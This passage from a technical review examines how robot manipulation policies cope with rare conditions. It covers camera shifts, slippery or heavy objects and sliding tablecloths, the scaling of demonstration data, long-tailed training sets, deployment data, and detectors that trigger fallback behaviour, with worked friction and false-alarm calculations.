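Pre-training seems to protect a policy much better against changes in appearance than against changes in position. Rewording the instruction hardly affected ACT, but neither did random English words, so ACT was probably not using the instruction.

The policies usually failed even before anything changed. ACT succeeded in 29.2% of one-arm attempts and 44.5% of two-arm attempts, while π0.5 succeeded in 21.2% of one-arm attempts and 12.6% of two-arm attempts. The averages in the table leave out tasks on which a policy's success rate was below 10% before any change. Morgan and colleagues also trained π0.5 with much smaller batches than ACT, which may have lowered its success rate.

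To check the simulation results on hardware, the team trained ACT on real recordings of five one-arm tasks and ran 20 trials of each under seven conditions. The simulated success rates accounted for about half of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.49). Simulation and hardware matched better on relative effects, differing by 12.3 percentage points on average when each success rate was divided by the rate in the unchanged scene.

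This is useful support for simulated testing, but the check did not include a moved camera or randomised object positions, which are among the changes that matter most in simulation. The seven conditions were an unchanged scene, four changes of colour or lighting, a larger or smaller object, and a missing instruction.

### A correctable shift under camera changes

Fei and colleagues take the drop in performance under camera changes as a sign that the models lack a real understanding of space. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* that the skill is mostly intact, but that the visual encoder, which turns images into numbers, passes distorted input to the rest of the model.

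If they are right, a small correction to those numbers should restore performance. They froze the whole of π0.5 and inserted one adjustment after the encoder:

corrected feature = (1 + γ) × feature + β

Each of the 2,048 feature channels has its own γ and β, which are the same for every image, making about 4,000 adjustable numbers in a model with billions. Training these numbers on one demonstration per task from the new viewpoint raised average success on LIBERO at unfamiliar viewpoints from 48.5% to 87.1%.

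A second method makes small changes to the encoder by adding to each weight matrix W the product of two thin matrices, BA, which limits the change to a few directions. It trains 4.7 million parameters and reached a 90.8% success rate. Adjusting the whole model in a similar way required training 467 million parameters and reached 90.3%. With the largest viewpoint changes, the encoder-only method still succeeded in 87.9% of attempts.

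Four thousand scale factors and offsets could hardly encode a new grasping skill, so this is strong evidence that π0.5 already had the skill and that much of the loss under camera changes is a correctable shift. Li and colleagues also explain mathematically why the correction works, assuming that the policy's output changes smoothly with the visual features, the right movements stay the same, and a simple linear correction can undo the shift. The last assumption is plausible for a moved camera but less so for a view that hides the cup. They also report consistent success on five tasks with a real arm after a single demonstration from a new viewpoint, but they don't give success rates.

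Luo and colleagues argue that a weakness lies later in the model. They erased the visual information about the arm and the target object at different depths of three VLA models and measured the error in the predicted movements. Erasing it in early layers increased the error a lot, but erasing it in the deepest layers had little effect. They conclude that the deeper layers make too little use of what the camera shows. However, the earlier layers may already have passed the information on, and the experiment used ordinary recordings with no moved cameras, so the result doesn't seriously weaken Li and colleagues' case.

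Someone who mounts a robot's camera in a new place can fix the problem by recording a few demonstrations from there. But if the camera gets knocked while the robot is reaching for a cup, nobody has recorded demonstrations from the new angle, and the 48.5% figure still applies.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer models have closed much of the gap on LIBERO-Plus as a whole. The first two rows below come from the final version of Fei and colleagues' benchmark, which leaves out tasks that nearly every model solved, so the scores in those rows are slightly lower than the ones given earlier. *CogACT2* (2026) reports the results for π0.5 and Cosmos Policy, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports those for its own model. None of the models trained on the changed scenes.

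| Model | Camera | Starting pose | All seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 13.8% | 6.0% | 53.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 31.9% | 69.6% |
| π0.5 | 78.4% | 73.6% | 84.4% |
| Cosmos Policy | 75.8% | 63.3% | 82.2% |
| ΔWAM | 60.9% | 96.2% | 87.8% |

Progress on one kind of change doesn't guarantee progress on another. ΔWAM handles changes in starting pose almost perfectly but is well behind π0.5 when the camera moves. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 86.7% overall and 58.1% with a moved camera, which rose to 95.4% after training on recordings that included such changes. *GreenWAM* (2026) reports 81.7% on camera changes. It also reports that Fast-WAM, another recent model, scores 97.6% on ordinary LIBERO and 49.1% on LIBERO-Plus. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) still falls to 9.8% when the camera moves.

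Scores also depend on which viewpoints the testers choose. π0.5 gets 78.4% under camera changes here, but it got 48.5% on Li and colleagues' viewpoints. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) trained Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 with cameras placed every 15° around the robot, then tested it from angles in between, all within 5° of a training angle. The model succeeded in 28.4% of attempts, or 38.4% with the paper's remedy, though some failures were due to the difficulty of the tasks themselves.

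Moved objects remain a particular weakness. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports that on LIBERO-Pro, another benchmark built from LIBERO, π0.5 succeeds in 96.0% of attempts when the objects have a new appearance but only 20.8% when they have new positions. The paper's own model succeeds in 57.5% of attempts with new positions, but it loses 36.5 points on LIBERO-Plus when the arm starts in a different pose. *StellaVLA* (2026) gives the policy a worked demonstration alongside its normal input. This adds 23.5 points under camera changes. It adds only 0.1 points under layout changes, because the demonstration shows where objects stood in a different scene.

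Even ΔWAM, which has the best overall score, fails nearly seven times as often in changed scenes (12.2% of attempts) as in unchanged ones (1.8%), a large gap for a household robot.

### How hard to squeeze a wet cup

All the changes so far affect what the robot sees or where things are. A wet cup may look the same as a dry one and stand in the same place, but the robot has to squeeze it harder.

Coulomb's law, which limits the sideways force under a foot, also limits the upward force that a gripper can apply to the side of a cup. If two fingers each press with force N, friction can support up to 2μN. To lift a cup of mass m with upward acceleration a, the gripper needs

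2μN ≥ m(g + a), or N ≥ m(g + a) / (2μ)

*Soft Rigid Hybrid Gripper with Inflatable Silicone Pockets for Tunable Frictional Grasping* (2026) uses the same condition for an object held still: total friction must be at least the object's weight.

Suppose a robot holds a 0.4 kg cup of tea, and the coefficient of friction between finger and cup is 0.8 when dry and 0.2 when wet or greasy.

| | Force per finger, μ = 0.8 | Force per finger, μ = 0.2 |
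|---|---|---|
| Held still | 2.5 N | 9.8 N |
| Lifted with an acceleration of 2 m/s² | 3.0 N | 11.8 N |

A policy that learned to squeeze with 5 N would apply twice the force needed to hold the dry cup and half the force needed to hold the wet one. A cup twice as heavy also needs twice the force. Squeezing everything with 12 N would hold both the dry cup and the wet one, but it could crush a paper cup.

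As with a foot on tile, the robot learns that the cup is slippery only when it starts to slide.

### Tests that vary weight and friction

Neither LIBERO-Plus nor Colosseum V2 lists friction or mass among its perturbations. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out uncertain friction, objects that alternately stick and slip, and anything that deforms. A high score on either benchmark is therefore no direct evidence that a robot can handle a wet cup.

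Some tests do vary friction, mostly with simulated multi-fingered hands. In *DexRepNet++* (2026), grasping success fell from 96.4% at a friction coefficient of 1.0 to 91.5% at 0.4 and 82.9% at 0.2, so failures became nearly five times as common. Success still fell less than the fourfold or fivefold rise in required force might suggest, perhaps because many of the grasps gripped harder than necessary or had fingers underneath the object.

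*PiHand* (2026) varied friction and mass separately for three grasping policies. Changes in surface friction affected all three similarly. With objects four times as heavy, one policy succeeded 11.7% less often, while the other two succeeded 52.8% and 67.2% less often. Each method was trained only once, but the results suggest that how a policy learns to grasp affects how much extra weight it can handle.

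For VLA models, the broadest test is *RoboTwin-Phys* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which varies 13 physical attributes, including mass, friction and the behaviour of the robot's joints. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites its results for two models. Success fell from 76.8% to 31.6% for π0.5 and from 91.8% to 44.2% for Fast-WAM, whereas randomising only the appearance and layout lowered success by at most 6 percentage points. The physical test also changed the camera's position and the table's shape, so the drop can't be attributed to friction and mass alone.

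The *RoboAda* experiments changed only the mass of simulated objects, making them 100 times heavier but identical in appearance. Cosmos Policy's success rate fell from 98.8% to 58.0%. This increase in weight is far beyond ordinary use, since a full cup might weigh two or three times as much as an empty one. A policy that still succeeds more than half the time under these conditions is fairly tolerant of weight.

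The remedy in that paper compares the arm's commands with its actual motion. If the arm moves half as far as commanded, the system infers that the arm's response has weakened and sends larger commands. It tracks several possible explanations, including that nothing has changed, and weights each by how well it predicts the arm's next movements. With the heavy objects, this raised success to 76.5%. The method needs several chunks of movement to identify a change. It also gets little evidence when a wet cup slides, because the arm can follow its planned path perfectly while the cup drops out of its fingers.

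*PhyDEX* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to a wet cup on real hardware, in which a robot arm threw cubes into a basket beyond its reach. The three cubes looked identical, but one was ordinary, one had a metal weight hidden near a corner, and one was hollow. The gripper's fingers had slippery tape on them whenever the robot used the hollow cube. Each policy trained on 300 demonstrations per cube and then made 50 throws with each.

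| Policy | Ordinary cube | Off-centre weight | Light cube, slippery fingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, without force sensing | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| ForceVLA, with force sensing at the wrist | 58% | 56% | 40% |

Each policy's drop from the first cube to the third could be due to chance when considered alone (p ≈ 0.09 and p ≈ 0.11 by Fisher's exact test), but chance is a less likely explanation when the two policies' results are pooled (p ≈ 0.02 by the Mantel–Haenszel test). The third cube was both lighter and more slippery, so the experiment can't separate the effect of friction from that of weight.

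All three cubes were in the training data, but they looked identical on camera, so the policy had to tell them apart by touch. ForceVLA's higher scores fit that explanation, although the two models differ in more than their sensors. In simulation, Vo and colleagues gave the models the true mass, centre of mass and friction, which raised success by 12.5 points for GR00T N1.7 and 24 points for ForceVLA on the simplest throwing task.

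The main simulated benchmark is weaker evidence about physics. All three models tested scored below 3%, but about 89% of the failures happened before the throw, mostly because the robot never got hold of the object.

A robot can also react to slipping without knowing the friction in advance. *Improved GelSight Tactile Sensor for Measuring Geometry and Slip* (2017) describes a gripper with a soft fingertip and a small camera inside that records how the fingertip deforms. When an object slipped during a lift, the robot put it down and gripped again with a force threshold 1.2 times higher. It achieved a stable grip in 88 of 99 attempts, after an average of 2.3 grasps. If the force rises in proportion to the threshold, going from the dry cup's 2.5 N to the wet cup's 9.8 N would take eight increases. Larger increases would reach the required force in fewer grasps but would be more likely to crush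 the object.

### A cloth that slides under the cup

A cup on a loose tablecloth repeats the problem of the mat underfoot. Suppose the 0.4 kg cup stands on a cloth weighing 0.1 kg, with a friction coefficient of 0.5 between cup and cloth and 0.2 between cloth and polished table. If one finger touches the cup before the other, the cup would slide over the cloth at

0.5 × 0.4 × 9.81 = 2.0 N

but the cloth slides over the table at

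0.2 × (0.4 + 0.1) × 9.81 = 1.0 N

The cloth slides first, carrying the cup and anything else on it. On a fixed surface with the same grip as the cloth, the cup would not have moved even if pushed twice as hard.

The target has then moved, which is one of the changes that VLA models handle worst. A policy that outputs movements in chunks may also finish the current chunk before it responds to the cup's new position. Neither LIBERO-Plus nor Colosseum V2 includes a sliding cloth. The nearest evidence is a demonstration by Li and colleagues, who pushed a block aside by hand while their adapted policy was reaching for it. The arm changed course and grasped the block, but the surface under it stayed still.

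## What more demonstrations and deployment data can add

When a robot fumbles cups in unfamiliar kitchens, its developers usually respond by collecting more recordings. If they have time to make 1,600, they could make them all in their own kitchen, make 50 in each of 32 kitchens, or record rare cases such as wet cups and loose tablecloths.

Recording in more kitchens also captures some rare conditions by chance. If one kitchen in 100 has a worktop glossy enough to confuse the cameras, a set of 32 kitchens has about a 28% chance of including one, and a set of 104 about a 65% chance. If the developers' own worktop is matt, making more recordings in their kitchen will not add a glossy one to the data.

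### More repetitions or more places

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how much a policy gains from more demonstrations and from more varied places and objects. They recorded people using a hand-held gripper, which let them collect data in any room without bringing a robot. In one experiment, they visited 32 places, used a different object in each, and recorded up to 120 demonstrations per place for two tasks: pouring water into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its mat. They then trained policies on data from 1 to 32 places, varying the number of demonstrations from each. A robot arm ran the policies in eight new places with new objects, and testers scored each step of the task.

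Adding places kept improving the score, but adding more demonstrations in each place soon stopped helping. The score levelled off at about 400 demonstrations with 8 places, 800 with 16 and 1,600 with 32, which is 50 per place in each case. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the same work in which the pouring policy scored 0.14 out of 1 after training in one place and 0.74 after training in sixteen. With four objects in each of the sixteen places instead of one, the policy scored 0.73.

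Lin and colleagues found that the shortfall from a perfect score roughly follows a power law:

1 − score ≈ β × (number of places)^(−α)

For the mouse task, a policy trained in 32 places scored 0.933, and the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places. These figures imply an α of about 0.5, so halving the shortfall takes roughly four times as many places, and a score of 0.999 would take around 100,000. The shortfall shrinks slowly for much the same reason that missing mass does when the tail follows a power law.

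The curve is based on six data points, too few to show whether it flattens out before 0.99, and Lin and colleagues did not test the prediction. But they did test policies for four tasks, using 50 demonstrations from each of 32 places, and these succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts in new places. For two of the tasks, four people collected all the data in one afternoon.

Variety in the surroundings is different from variety in how people move. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) varied the shape of the arm's path during demonstrations and found that consistent movements work better when the dataset is large. A large dataset already covers many starting positions, so extra paths mostly give the policy conflicting examples to copy. *DiscoDemo* (2026), which generates demonstrations automatically, found that success was more closely associated with the variety of the whole dataset than with the number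 of different solutions for one scene. Amirian and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 300 demonstrations from six people of mixed skill produced a worse policy than 200 from one experienced person.

### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

The American company Physical Intelligence ran a similar comparison with whole homes. In *π0.5* (2025), it trained versions of that model on recordings of mobile robots in 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. Every version received the same number of distinct training samples, so the comparison varied the range of locations but not the amount of data. The robots then put dishes in a sink, packed a drawer, put away laundry and made a bed in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were absent from training.

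Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. The version trained in 104 locations did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test rooms, so about a hundred locations were enough to make up most of the performance lost to ordinary differences between homes.

Performance also depended on earlier training with recordings from other kinds of robot. All these versions had that training, and versions without it did significantly worse, even when their recordings came from the test rooms. The robots' ability to pick up objects improved faster for familiar categories than for unfamiliar ones.

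In three real homes, the full model succeeded consistently at a variety of tasks, many lasting two to five minutes. This is good evidence that the policy can handle a typical new home, but little evidence about the tail, because a condition found in one home in 100 has only a 3% chance of appearing in a sample of three. Matching a policy trained in the test rooms doesn't show that the model can handle rare conditions either, because both policies could fail on a wet cup if neither set of recordings contained one.

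### Larger collections in 2026

Newer models train on far more data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, compares versions of a model trained first on different amounts of recordings from hand-held grippers, then on the same robot data. On four household tasks in unfamiliar places, success was 26% with no gripper recordings, 53% with about 2,500 hours and 75% with 20,000. The last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, added 6 percentage points. Smaller samples probably cover fewer places too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more repetition from that of more variety.

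Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model, DYNA-2, trained on more than a million hours of video from cameras worn by people, and says that performance improves "smoothly and predictably" as the amount of video grows. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that the average score on 14 tasks was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million.

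The average can hide a sudden jump in a single task. Success at turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours of data and reached 90% at a million. If that task is one of the 14 in the average and all are weighted equally, it accounts for more than six of the last eight points. An engineer therefore can't use a smooth average to predict how much data a particular rare task will need.

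Most comparisons at a similar dataset size favour variety. Amirian and colleagues cite tests of the robot model RT-1 in which removing a quarter of the tasks, which made up only 3% of the data, hurt generalisation as much as removing 49% of the data. They also cite a counterexample, in which Long and colleagues (2026) kept the human video at 200,000 clips and found no consistent gain from increasing the variety of scenes, objects or interactions alone. Changing which clips were used in that study moved the success rate by only one or two percentage points, so a benefit from variety may have been too small to detect.

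New material keeps appearing even in very large collections. The first release of HubEgo-100K contains 10,124 hours of people doing skilled work, filmed by 12,227 contributors. Its descriptions use 3,709 different nouns, and when the recordings are put in random order, about 84 of those nouns first appear in the last tenth of the hours.

### Training sets with few examples of some tasks

Two 2026 studies examined what happens when a training set has few demonstrations of some tasks. *Beyond the Majority* built the test set-up, and *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* reused it in October. The researchers chose ten simulated tasks from LIBERO and ranked them by how common each skill is in Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of robot recordings. They drew the number of demonstrations per task from a Pareto (power-law) distribution. The most common task, moving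 a bowl onto a plate, got 46 demonstrations, and the rarest, putting a wine bottle on a rack, got five.

*Beyond the Majority* trained MiniVLA, a small VLA model, on this skewed set and on a balanced one with 38 to 47 demonstrations per task. The table shows the average results for groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Three commonest | 73.7% | 54.1% |
| Seven rarer | 42.9% | 14.8% |

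The skewed set is also much smaller (154 demonstrations rather than 435), so some of the loss comes from having less data overall. The most common task had 46 demonstrations in both sets, yet its success rate fell from 78.9% to 56.7%. The policy had evidently been learning something about that task from demonstrations of the other tasks.

The obvious fix is to show the rare tasks more often during training. *Beyond the Majority* chose recordings from task j with probability

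pⱼ = nⱼ^q / (sum of nᵢ^q over all tasks)

where nⱼ is the task's number of demonstrations. With q = 1 the skew stays as it is, and with q = 0 every task appears equally often. Lowering q to 0.25 raises the wine-rack task's share of training from 3.2% to 7.9%. Overall success barely changed, at 27.1% compared with 26.5% without rebalancing. Two milder settings both gave 25.1%. Five recordings show the bottle in at most five positions, and repeating them doesn't show the arm how to reach a sixth.

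The paper's own remedy supplies new positions by taking the part of a common task where the arm approaches an object, swapping in an object from a rare task, and giving the clip a label such as "approach the wine bottle". In simulation, this means rendering the scene again with the new object. With real recordings, software finds the original object in the image and paints the new one over it. Six such clips per task raised average success in simulation from 26.5% to 36.1%, but nine raised it only to 32.0%, perhaps because too many clips showed only the approach. On a real arm running π0, success rose from 39.1% to 54.1%.

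The October study suggests that imbalanced training data is another cause of failure. Researchers placed two objects on either side of a container and trained the policy on up to 20 times as many recordings of fetching one as the other. The greater the imbalance, the more often the arm first moved towards the common object when told to fetch the rare one. Hiding the relevant part of the image strengthened this tendency.

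Their remedy uses that observation. During training, it hides the tenth of the image patches most relevant to the instruction and the movement, then computes

training output = prediction from full image − 0.3 × prediction from masked image

Training pushes this difference towards the demonstrated movement, so the policy has to rely more on the patches that were hidden. The extra training signal has a weight of 0 for the most common task and 1 for the rarest. The robot uses only the ordinary prediction during operation.

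The table gives average success rates from the October study for the three commonest and three rarest tasks.

| Training | MiniVLA, common | MiniVLA, rare | π0.5, common | π0.5, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 69.2% | 43.6% | 63.6% | 43.6% |
| Skewed set | 60.1% | 16.2% | 65.2% | 14.2% |
| Skewed set with swapped objects | 68.7% | 11.3% | 64.4% | 19.0% |
| Skewed set with masking | 74.5% | 23.5% | 71.2% | 21.6% |

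On the three rarest tasks, MiniVLA succeeded in 23.5% of attempts with masking, about twice its 11.3% with swapped objects. For π0.5 the difference was much smaller, 21.6% against 19.0%. Compared with plain training on the skewed set, masking raised each model's success rate by about seven percentage points, roughly a quarter of the drop the skew had caused. For MiniVLA, nearly three-quarters of that gain came from one task, putting a wine bottle on a cabinet.

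The π0.5 results deserve less weight because the paper labels them "synthetic" without explaining the word. With balanced data, they are also within two percentage points of MiniVLA's on nine of the ten tasks, which is surprising for such different models. On two real arms, masking beat object swapping by 6 to 8 points on average across six tasks. The arms still succeeded in only 8% to 18% of attempts at the rarest of those tasks.

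### Rare conditions within a common task

Both studies concern rare tasks, which the policy can identify from the instruction. For example, "put the wine bottle on the rack" indicates that the policy needs an unusual movement. However, an instruction may not mention a rare surface condition, as when someone asks for a cup of tea and the cup is greasy.

If carrying tea is the most common task in the training set, the masking method gives its recordings an extra weight of 0, including any that show a greasy cup. Engineers could weight the greasy-cup recordings separately only if someone had labelled them. Swapping objects works while the robot is reaching, because that movement doesn't depend on the object's weight or friction, but a greasy cup needs a different movement once the fingers close.

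The October study's test of rare surroundings came closer to rare conditions. The arm put a green block into a box in six scenes, which had between 5 and 50 recordings each. Masking raised average success in simulation from 34.7% to 37.6%, a smaller gain than on the ten-task test. None of the scenes changed the block's grip or weight.

Large models may need fewer examples of a rare task because they can combine what they learned from others. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes the first signs of this ability, including the use of new kitchen appliances. According to Live in the Future, the model's training data contained two episodes with an air fryer, neither of which involved cooking. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup* reports that the robot still made a passable attempt to cook a sweet potato in one, and succeeded when a person talked it through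 the steps. Spoken coaching would help much less with a slipping cup, because the robot must react before a person could finish giving instructions.

### Rare cases from working robots

Robots that do paid work could collect rare cases without anyone staging them. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of an interview with Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, and a colleague, real-world use exposes weaknesses that benchmarks miss. On Physical Intelligence's website, a company whose robots fold customers' clothes in laundromats and homes reports better folds, faster work and progress in reducing the number of interventions by remote staff.

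Felix and Yanase (2026), in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, argue that who collects the data matters more than how much they collect. The same few teams tend to return to similar situations, so the share of deployment conditions missing from the data shrinks slowly, while each independent contributor adds a new setting. They propose a community of developers who use a common low-cost robot, which their own company is building. They have not yet tested whether this approach improves a policy.

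In *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, Chris Paxton is sceptical of the data's value. He argues that customers need success rates of about 97% to 99.9%, and that the easiest way to reach those rates is to constrain the job until little can vary. A robot doing such a job rarely encounters anything new. Failures also become rarer as the robot improves. In one of his examples, a Xiaomi robot that inserts nuts raised its success rate from 90.2% to 98% in about four months. Its failures fell from 98 to 20 per 1,000 attempts, so collecting each failure took about five times as many attempts.

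A rough calculation shows when each side is right. Call a failure useful if it occurs under a rare condition that training missed. Then

robot-hours per useful failure = 1 / (attempts per hour × chance of a rare condition × chance of failing under it)

Suppose each rare condition occurs on one attempt in 10,000 and makes the robot fail half the time. A home has 500 such conditions and a tightly controlled factory has five. All the figures are invented.

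| | Home robot | Factory robot |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per hour | 10 | 60 |
| Rare conditions | 500 | 5 |
| Robot-hours per useful failure of any kind | 4 | 67 |
| Robot-hours per useful failure under one given condition | 2,000 | 333 |

The home robot has a useful failure every four hours, but a failure with a greasy cup only every 2,000 hours. If a policy needs 50 examples of greasy cups, the number Lin and colleagues recommend per place, collecting them takes 100,000 robot-hours. A thousand home robots that each work two hours a day would need 50 days, and ten would need almost 14 years. The factory robot collects examples of a given condition faster because it repeats its job more often, but once its five conditions are solved, more of its data won't help a household robot.

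Paxton's point about scarcity applies to each condition separately. If training cuts the chance of dropping a greasy cup from one in two to one in 20, the next dropped greasy cup takes 20,000 hours to find instead of 2,000. But training on greasy cups doesn't make loose tablecloths any rarer, so conditions the training didn't cover keep causing failures at the same rate.

The case for fleets is therefore strong when many robots work in homes, but weak for small fleets or factories. Paxton makes an exception for homes, where companies such as Weave Robotics and 1X can have a person take over remotely when the robot gets stuck. He expects the growing number of robots to solve the problem eventually if they do varied work and their owners share the data, but he considers remote takeovers a painfully slow way to collect the right examples. In the calculation above, a thousand home robots would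 produce 500 useful failures a day, each a dropped cup or a worse accident in a customer's home. A recording of the drop doesn't show the correct grip, so someone also has to demonstrate it.

Developers can get more from deployment by using recordings they would once have discarded. *LDA-1B* (2026) reports a 10% gain from adding low-quality recordings that usually harm training. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes a model that learns from varied recordings of robots doing useful work, with less need for carefully repeated demonstrations. These methods make ordinary recordings more useful, but they can't supply examples of rare conditions, such as a greasy cup, that the recordings don't contain.

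### Generated rare cases

Developers can generate examples of a rare case without waiting for it to occur or damaging anything. Felix and Yanase propose this for dangerous situations that would be unethical to stage. However, the examples must be accurate in the ways that matter, and generation methods differ in what they reproduce reliably.

Editing a recording's images can change how the scene looks while keeping the recorded movement. This works for a new tablecloth or an unfamiliar bottle, but it can be harmful for a wet cup. Suppose a recording shows the gripper holding a dry cup with 5 N per finger, and software adds drops of water to the images. In the earlier example, holding the wet cup takes 9.8 N, so the edited recording teaches the robot a grip that is too weak to hold it.

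Simulated scenes can vary position and layout too. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes the benchmark RoboCasa365 as having more than 2,500 generated kitchens and 3,200 objects, far more kitchens than most teams could visit. Such variety doesn't guarantee that a policy can combine its skills. Xiaomi's model succeeded in 80.2% of attempts at short tasks from its training, 57.1% at longer tasks from its training and 32.1% at longer tasks it had not practised. For π0.5, the figures were 39.6%, 7.1% and 1.2%.

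Training on simulated variety also helps mainly with the factors that were varied, as Fei and colleagues found when they retrained a model on data with moved cameras. A simulated kitchen contains a greasy cup only if someone thinks to include one, although they can then simulate the grease easily by lowering a friction coefficient.

Learned world models could in principle produce events that nobody programmed, but they learn from the same unbalanced data as the policies. *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* tested image and video models on three kinds of scene: an ordinary tool doing its usual job, an unusual but workable substitute, and a tool that could not do the job. The models did worse on the unusual and impossible scenes than on the ordinary ones. Image models often failed to show the correct change in the object, and video models were also inconsistent from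 moment to moment.

A policy trained on such videos could learn that a greasy cup stays put, because cups in most videos do. Dong and colleagues found that predictions of object motion improve slowly with more video, which suggests that extra footage alone won't fix this soon. For now, a simulator with the finger's friction coefficient set to 0.2 is a better source of slipping cups, even though its cups won't look wet.

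## Noticing unfamiliar conditions and falling back

No matter how many rare cases developers record or simulate, a home robot will eventually encounter one they left out. It may still avoid an accident if it notices the problem in time and switches to a fallback, a simpler or more cautious behaviour for when the main policy or sensors can't be trusted. Detecting such problems is hard because the detector has to recognise conditions nobody anticipated without interrupting the thousands of ordinary trips in between.

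### What detectors measure

Most detectors boil the robot's situation down to one number, a score, and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold.

One common score is reconstruction error, which SlipSense uses: a network trained on normal sensor readings rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly.

Disagreement among models is another sign of unfamiliar conditions. If engineers train five copies of a policy from different random starting weights, the copies output similar movements in situations where the demonstrations make clear what to do. In other situations, the training data doesn't force the copies to agree, so their outputs vary more. But running five copies of a VLA model with billions of parameters takes a lot of computation.

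A single network can instead learn to predict its own error. It outputs an estimate and a variance, and training minimises

loss = ½ × (squared error / variance + log variance)

A large variance shrinks the first term but increases the second. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error the network typically makes on similar inputs, so if the typical error is 0.2, the best variance is 0.04. But nothing forces the predicted variance to be large on an input unlike anything in training.

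Some policies output movements in chunks. The robot usually carries out only the first part of a chunk before planning again, so successive plans overlap in time and can be compared. Disagreement between them is another sign that the policy may be about to fail, for example when one plan takes the gripper to the left of a kettle and the next takes it to the right.

### Setting the threshold on normal runs

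Engineers often have plenty of successful runs and few failures, so they set the threshold on the successes. Conformal calibration does this with a guarantee. The robot completes M successful runs, and the engineer sorts the highest score from each. To keep the false-alarm rate below δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest of these, where

k = (M + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

If the next successful run comes from the same distribution, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most δ. With 50 runs and a δ of 5%, the threshold is the second-highest score. With ten runs, even using the highest score as the threshold limits this probability only to 1 in 11, or about 9%. Limiting it to 1% requires at least 99 runs.

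This doesn't cover missed failures, so a detector that never raises an alarm would pass. It also assumes that conditions stay the same, and a rare condition violates that assumption.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, address missed failures by calibrating on failed runs as well. Their method looks for a threshold that limits false alarms and also catches a required share of failures by the time they begin. If it can't find one, it gives no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test runs, depending on the target. When it did give one, it always met both requirements on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, it met the false-alarm limit in only 40% to 86% of cases, but the ordinary conformal thresholds tested alongside it did so in at most 21%.

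### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a hazard occurs in one episode in 1,000. A detector catches 90% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe episodes. With p as the hazard rate, d as the detection rate and f as the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f) = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999) ≈ 8%

In 100,000 episodes, the detector catches 90 hazards, misses 10 and raises 999 false alarms.

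A thousand home robots making ten trips a day each would meet ten hazards a day, detect nine of them and raise about 100 false alarms. If a remote operator spends five minutes on each alarm, that is about nine hours of work a day, more than eight of them spent on false alarms. Operators may also start to dismiss alarms without checking them, since about eleven in twelve would be false.

There are about 11 false alarms for each real one, so responding to every alarm is still worthwhile if an accident is more than 11 times as bad as an unnecessary response. Slowing down for a few seconds easily meets that test if it prevents the accident, but calling a person might not. A robot can therefore slow down at a low alarm threshold and stop or ask for help only at a higher one.

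Combining two detectors changes the balance. The table assumes that each has the rates above and that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Hazards caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| Alarm if either detector triggers | 99% | 2% | 5% |
| Alarm only if both trigger | 81% | 0.01% | 89% |

Real detectors do worse than the last row because their mistakes tend to coincide. Glare on a polished floor could upset both at once.

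False-alarm rates also need a unit, such as per check or per trip. A detector that checks 50 times a second makes 1,000 checks on a 20-second trip. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, almost every trip would have at least one.

A detector may have a high share of real alarms in a published test simply because failures were common in it. Podolinsky and colleagues report that at least 58% to 71% of their detector's alarms are real, depending on the target. The strictest false-alarm limit they tried was 10%. At that false-alarm rate, and with one hazard in 1,000 episodes, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught every hazard.

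### Walking blind when the camera fails

False alarms matter less when falling back does little to disrupt the robot's task. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree Go2 robot dog to ignore its depth camera when the images become unreliable and keep walking using proprioception alone.

The method uses a teacher and a student, as in the friction work described earlier. The teacher learns to walk in simulation with an accurate height map of the ground, which a small network compresses into 64 numbers. On rough ground, slopes and stairs, the simulator replaces those numbers with zeros in 40% of episodes, so the teacher also learns to walk without the map. On gaps and beams, the teacher always has the map, because a robot needs to see a gap to jump it.

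The student estimates the 64 numbers from depth images and predicts a variance for each, trained with the loss above. At random moments, for 0.1 to 5 seconds, the simulator blanks the images, fills them with noise or covers parts of them with rectangles. During these bursts the student learns to copy the teacher's blind movements.

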